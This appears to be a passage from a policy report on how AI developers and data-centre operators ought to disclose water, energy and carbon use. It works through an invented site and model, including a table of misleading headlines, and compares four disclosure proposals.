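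For every indirect figure, a company should also state whether it counts gross or net evaporation from hydropower, how much of that evaporation it assigns to electricity, and whether withdrawal includes water that passes through turbines. Masanet compared three datasets that an American analyst could reasonably use. One assigns all gross evaporation to electricity, while the other two start from net evaporation but divide it differently. He wants researchers to agree on a common rule. *Water and the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a German Marshall Fund policy brief, recommends developing a standard method modelled on the one for carbon from purchased electricity. Until then, a company can publish the litres per kilowatt-hour it assumed, so that readers can substitute their own figure.

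### Fields for each model

A developer should report water use separately for each type of task, giving the number of tasks, the median, the mean and a high value such as the 95th percentile, which one task in 20 exceeds. It should also report water use for training, with the final run separate from earlier experiments.

Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a similar form for open models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers would record the hardware, training time, region and water use, and how they estimated them. Developers who could not get the data centre's WUE could use a regional default marked with its quality and uncertainty, or write "data unavailable".

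The quality mark is a good idea, but a regional default hides the differences between sites. Raza and colleagues' estimates have a similar weakness. They put the water used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 at 40 to 88 million litres (11 to 23 million gallons), including water for electricity. For each of the nine models they estimated, the top of the range is about 2.2 times the bottom. This suggests they applied the same range of water rates to every model, regardless of the training site.

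They also want to track modified versions of open models, which they say can together take more computing than the original. Their example does not support this. They cite 146 documented versions of Llama 3, which needed at most 500 chip-hours each. The total is at most 73,000 chip-hours, about 1% of the 7.7 million for the original. There may be thousands of undocumented versions, but the original model's training and use are the better place to start.

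### An invented example

The site in this table is invented. Its computers use 500 million kilowatt-hours a year, and the local grid consumes 2.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. For each field, the last column gives a headline that disclosing it would help prevent.

| Field | Invented value | Misleading headline |
|---|---|---|
| Annual intake | 240 million litres (63 million gallons) | "Data centre to use 1.1 billion litres a year" (the peak day times 365) |
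| Monthly intake | January 2 million litres, July 66 million | "Data centre uses no more water than an office building" (true in January) |
| Peak-day intake | 3 million litres (793,000 gallons), 4.6 times the average | "Data centre needs only as much water as 1,260 homes" (true on average) |
| Source | 168 million litres of drinking water from an aquifer, 72 million reclaimed | "Data centre takes 240 million litres of drinking water" |
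| Discharge | 60 million litres, to a sewer and then a river | "A quarter of the water goes back where it came from" |
| Consumption | 180 million litres (48 million gallons) | "Data centre evaporates 240 million litres" |
| Cooling design | Closed loops indoors; cooling towers above 18 °C, dry coolers below | "Closed-loop data centre needs no water" |
| WUE | 0.48 by intake (Category 1), 0.36 by consumption | "Site meets 0.4-litre limit" (true only by consumption) |
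| PUE | 1.2 (Category 3) | "Site ends its water use" (after a switch to dry coolers that raises the PUE) |
| Indirect consumption, by location | 1.5 billion litres (396 million gallons) | "Data centre's total water use is 240 million litres" |
| Indirect consumption, by contract | 305 million litres (81 million gallons), with 80% of power from a distant wind farm | "Wind deal cuts region's water use by 80%" |
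| Hydropower rule | Net evaporation, shared among the reservoirs' uses; 900 million litres by location without hydropower | "Water footprint jumps by two-thirds" (after a change of rule) |
| Indirect withdrawal | 24 billion litres (6.3 billion gallons), without turbine flow | "Data centre drains 24 billion litres from town" |
| Power stations | 35% of supply from high-stress basins | "Reclaimed water makes data centre drought-proof" |

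Most of these headlines give a correct number but leave out another that changes its meaning. Industry representatives, for example, cite a Virginia study to say that most data centres use no more water than a large office building. Cooley and Shimabuku found that 91% of the 65 large data centres in their dataset withdrew more than a large office building, and the median one withdrew 6.7 times as much. Both claims may be right, because "most data centres" includes many small ones.

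Suppose a lab runs a model at this site, where each kilowatt-hour of computing consumes 0.36 litres of water directly and 1.2 × 2.5 = 3 litres through electricity. The figures below are also invented and include both amounts.

| Task | Tasks a year | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short text answer | 20 billion | 1.0 mL | 1.7 mL | 6.7 mL |
| Agent session | 100 million | 1.3 L | 3.0 L | 10 L |

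The final training run consumed another 67 million litres (18 million gallons), and earlier experiments consumed 101 million (27 million gallons). If the lab published only the median water use per task, the figure would be about a millilitre. The mean is 17 millilitres, because agent sessions make up 0.5% of the tasks but use 90% of the water.

### What a lab should obtain from its landlord

A lab that rents computers should have a contract that requires the landlord to supply the data. For each site and month, the lab needs the electricity its own servers used, the site's water intake and consumption per kilowatt-hour of computing, the PUE and the water sources. It also needs its share of the site's computing on the peak day, details of any power contracts the landlord credits to it, and permission to publish the data.

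Monthly data matter because water use can vary widely over the year. If the invented site's computers run steadily all year, the site takes in 1.55 litres per kilowatt-hour in July and 0.05 in January. A training run of 10 million kilowatt-hours would take 15.5 million litres (4.1 million gallons) in July but only about half a million in January. The annual rate would give 4.8 million litres in either month. The lab should also state that its water is part of the landlord's total, so that nobody adds the two together.

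### How four proposals differ

Masanet, Cooley and Shimabuku, ITIF and the AI Now Institute all want figures for individual sites, but they ask for different ones.

| | Masanet | Cooley and Shimabuku | ITIF | AI Now Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Not specified | Monthly | Yearly; quarterly for large sites | Monthly |
| Quantities | Withdrawal, intake, consumption, discharge | Withdrawal, consumption | Withdrawal, consumption, discharge where relevant | "Usage" and consumption, not defined |
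| Peak day | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Sources | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooling design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in monthly reports |
| Indirect water | Not listed | Energy sources only | Yes, reported separately | Not listed |

Masanet's list is the most precise about quantities, but it is mainly for researchers. Cooley and Shimabuku's list or ITIF's would be more useful to a utility, since both include the peak day. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* also recommends reporting peaks. None of the four proposals covers individual models.

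ITIF wants better oversight so that data centre construction can continue, while AI Now wants to stop or slow it. AI Now wants cities to reject large water users unless they prove that their conservation measures work, and to cut off water to operators who break their commitments. ITIF prefers efficiency standards and larger fines. But both want mandatory reporting that overrides claims of confidentiality, so people can support disclosure whether they favour or oppose data centres.

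New disclosure rules could bring back the old confusion if they use different terms. Climate XChange's *Transparency and Accountability*, a guide for state policymakers, calls for disclosing "gross and net" water consumption, which probably means intake and consumption.

### Secrecy, cost and context

According to the German Marshall Fund, operators object that competitors could use a site's water data to work out how it is run. The objection has some merit. An engineer who knows a site's WUE, PUE and weather can make a good guess at its cooling system, and daily electricity figures might show when a lab is training a large model. Monthly totals published six months late would reveal much less, and the utility could still receive daily figures in confidence.

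Delaying publication does not work for a proposed site, because the council needs the forecasts before it votes. AI Now reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing or planned data centre had signed confidentiality agreements. It wants states to ban these agreements and allow no trade-secret exemption for water figures. ITIF would let companies protect some operating details, but not total withdrawal and consumption, sources, peak-day demand or plans for the full site. ITIF's position seems about right. Where a calculation depends on private data, such as how a landlord divides water among its customers, an independent auditor could check it and publish the result, but the operator would still need to publish the site's totals.

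Cost is a more serious objection for small sites than for large ones, which already receive water bills and can meter their discharge cheaply. Masanet cites an estimate of about 13,000 midsize data centres run by American businesses for their own use. ITIF suggests a reporting threshold of around 1 megawatt, with a simpler form for sites below about 5 megawatts. AI Now would require a special application from anyone using 7.48 million gallons (28 million litres) of water a month. If that limit applies to average monthly use, it is too high, because the median site in Cooley and Shimabuku's data withdraws about 3.7 million gallons a month. The invented site's average would also fall below the limit, even though it uses more than twice that amount in July.

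Companies are also right to fear that opponents will quote their figures out of context, and no disclosure form can prevent this. But when a company publishes nothing, people use permits and models instead, as Hao did with Google's maximum in Cerrillos, and these can make its use look larger than it is. Companies that add context also need to choose comparisons carefully. The German Marshall Fund compares the 228 billion gallons that American data centres consumed in 2023 with 2.9 trillion gallons (11 trillion litres) used on lawns. The first figure includes water consumed at power stations, while the second is water applied to grass, some of which soaks into the ground. The gap is large enough that lawns still use more despite this mismatch, but the same mismatch could make a closer comparison misleading.

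### When a target moves the burden

If regulators or investors judge a site by one number, the operator can improve that number by making another one worse. Suppose the invented site switches entirely to dry coolers, which raises its PUE from 1.2 to 1.3. Its direct water consumption falls by 180 million litres, to almost zero. But the site uses another 50 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, and generating that electricity consumes 125 million litres (33 million gallons) of water at the grid's average rate. Total water consumption falls by only 3%, yet the company can announce that it has eliminated water use for cooling. The switch may still be worthwhile if the site's aquifer is short of water and the power stations' rivers are not.

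Other targets have similar weaknesses. An operator can lower its annual WUE by moving work from summer to winter, which helps the utility, but adding work in winter also lowers WUE without helping the utility. ITIF proposes a limit on direct and indirect water consumption per unit of computing electricity, with tighter limits in stressed basins. This would count water use shifted to power stations, but total water use could still grow with the site. ITIF would also give credit for reclaimed water, which could reward a company for evaporating water needed to maintain a river's flow.

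A better target limits the use of whatever is scarce locally, such as peak-day litres where pipes are too small, or dry-season consumption where the river runs low. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* proposes that data centres become "Water Capacity Neutral", leaving the host town its spare capacity for future development. A storage tank holding a million litres (264,000 gallons) could help by cutting the invented site's peak day from 3 million litres to 2 million, if the operator refilled it in cooler weather.

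An operator could also meet a peak-water limit by using more electricity on the hottest afternoon. ITIF therefore wants water and energy regulators to review large projects together, using the expected peak load, how that load varies over the day and the project's sensitivity to drought. The other fields in the disclosure help check any target because they show where meeting the target shifted the burden.

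### The same fields for energy and carbon

An electricity disclosure needs the annual total, the peak demand, the PUE and its category, any on-site generation, and separate figures for training and each type of task. The invented site uses 600 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 68 megawatts, but the grid operator has to plan for its peak demand on the hottest afternoon.

Carbon figures need both accounting methods. If the local grid emits 350 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the site's electricity use causes 210,000 tonnes of emissions a year by the location-based method. Counting the contracted wind power as zero-emission reduces the figure to 42,000 tonnes. A carbon disclosure has to name the grid but can leave out the river basin. Preferably, it should also give hourly or monthly values, because emissions per kilowatt-hour depend on which power stations are running.
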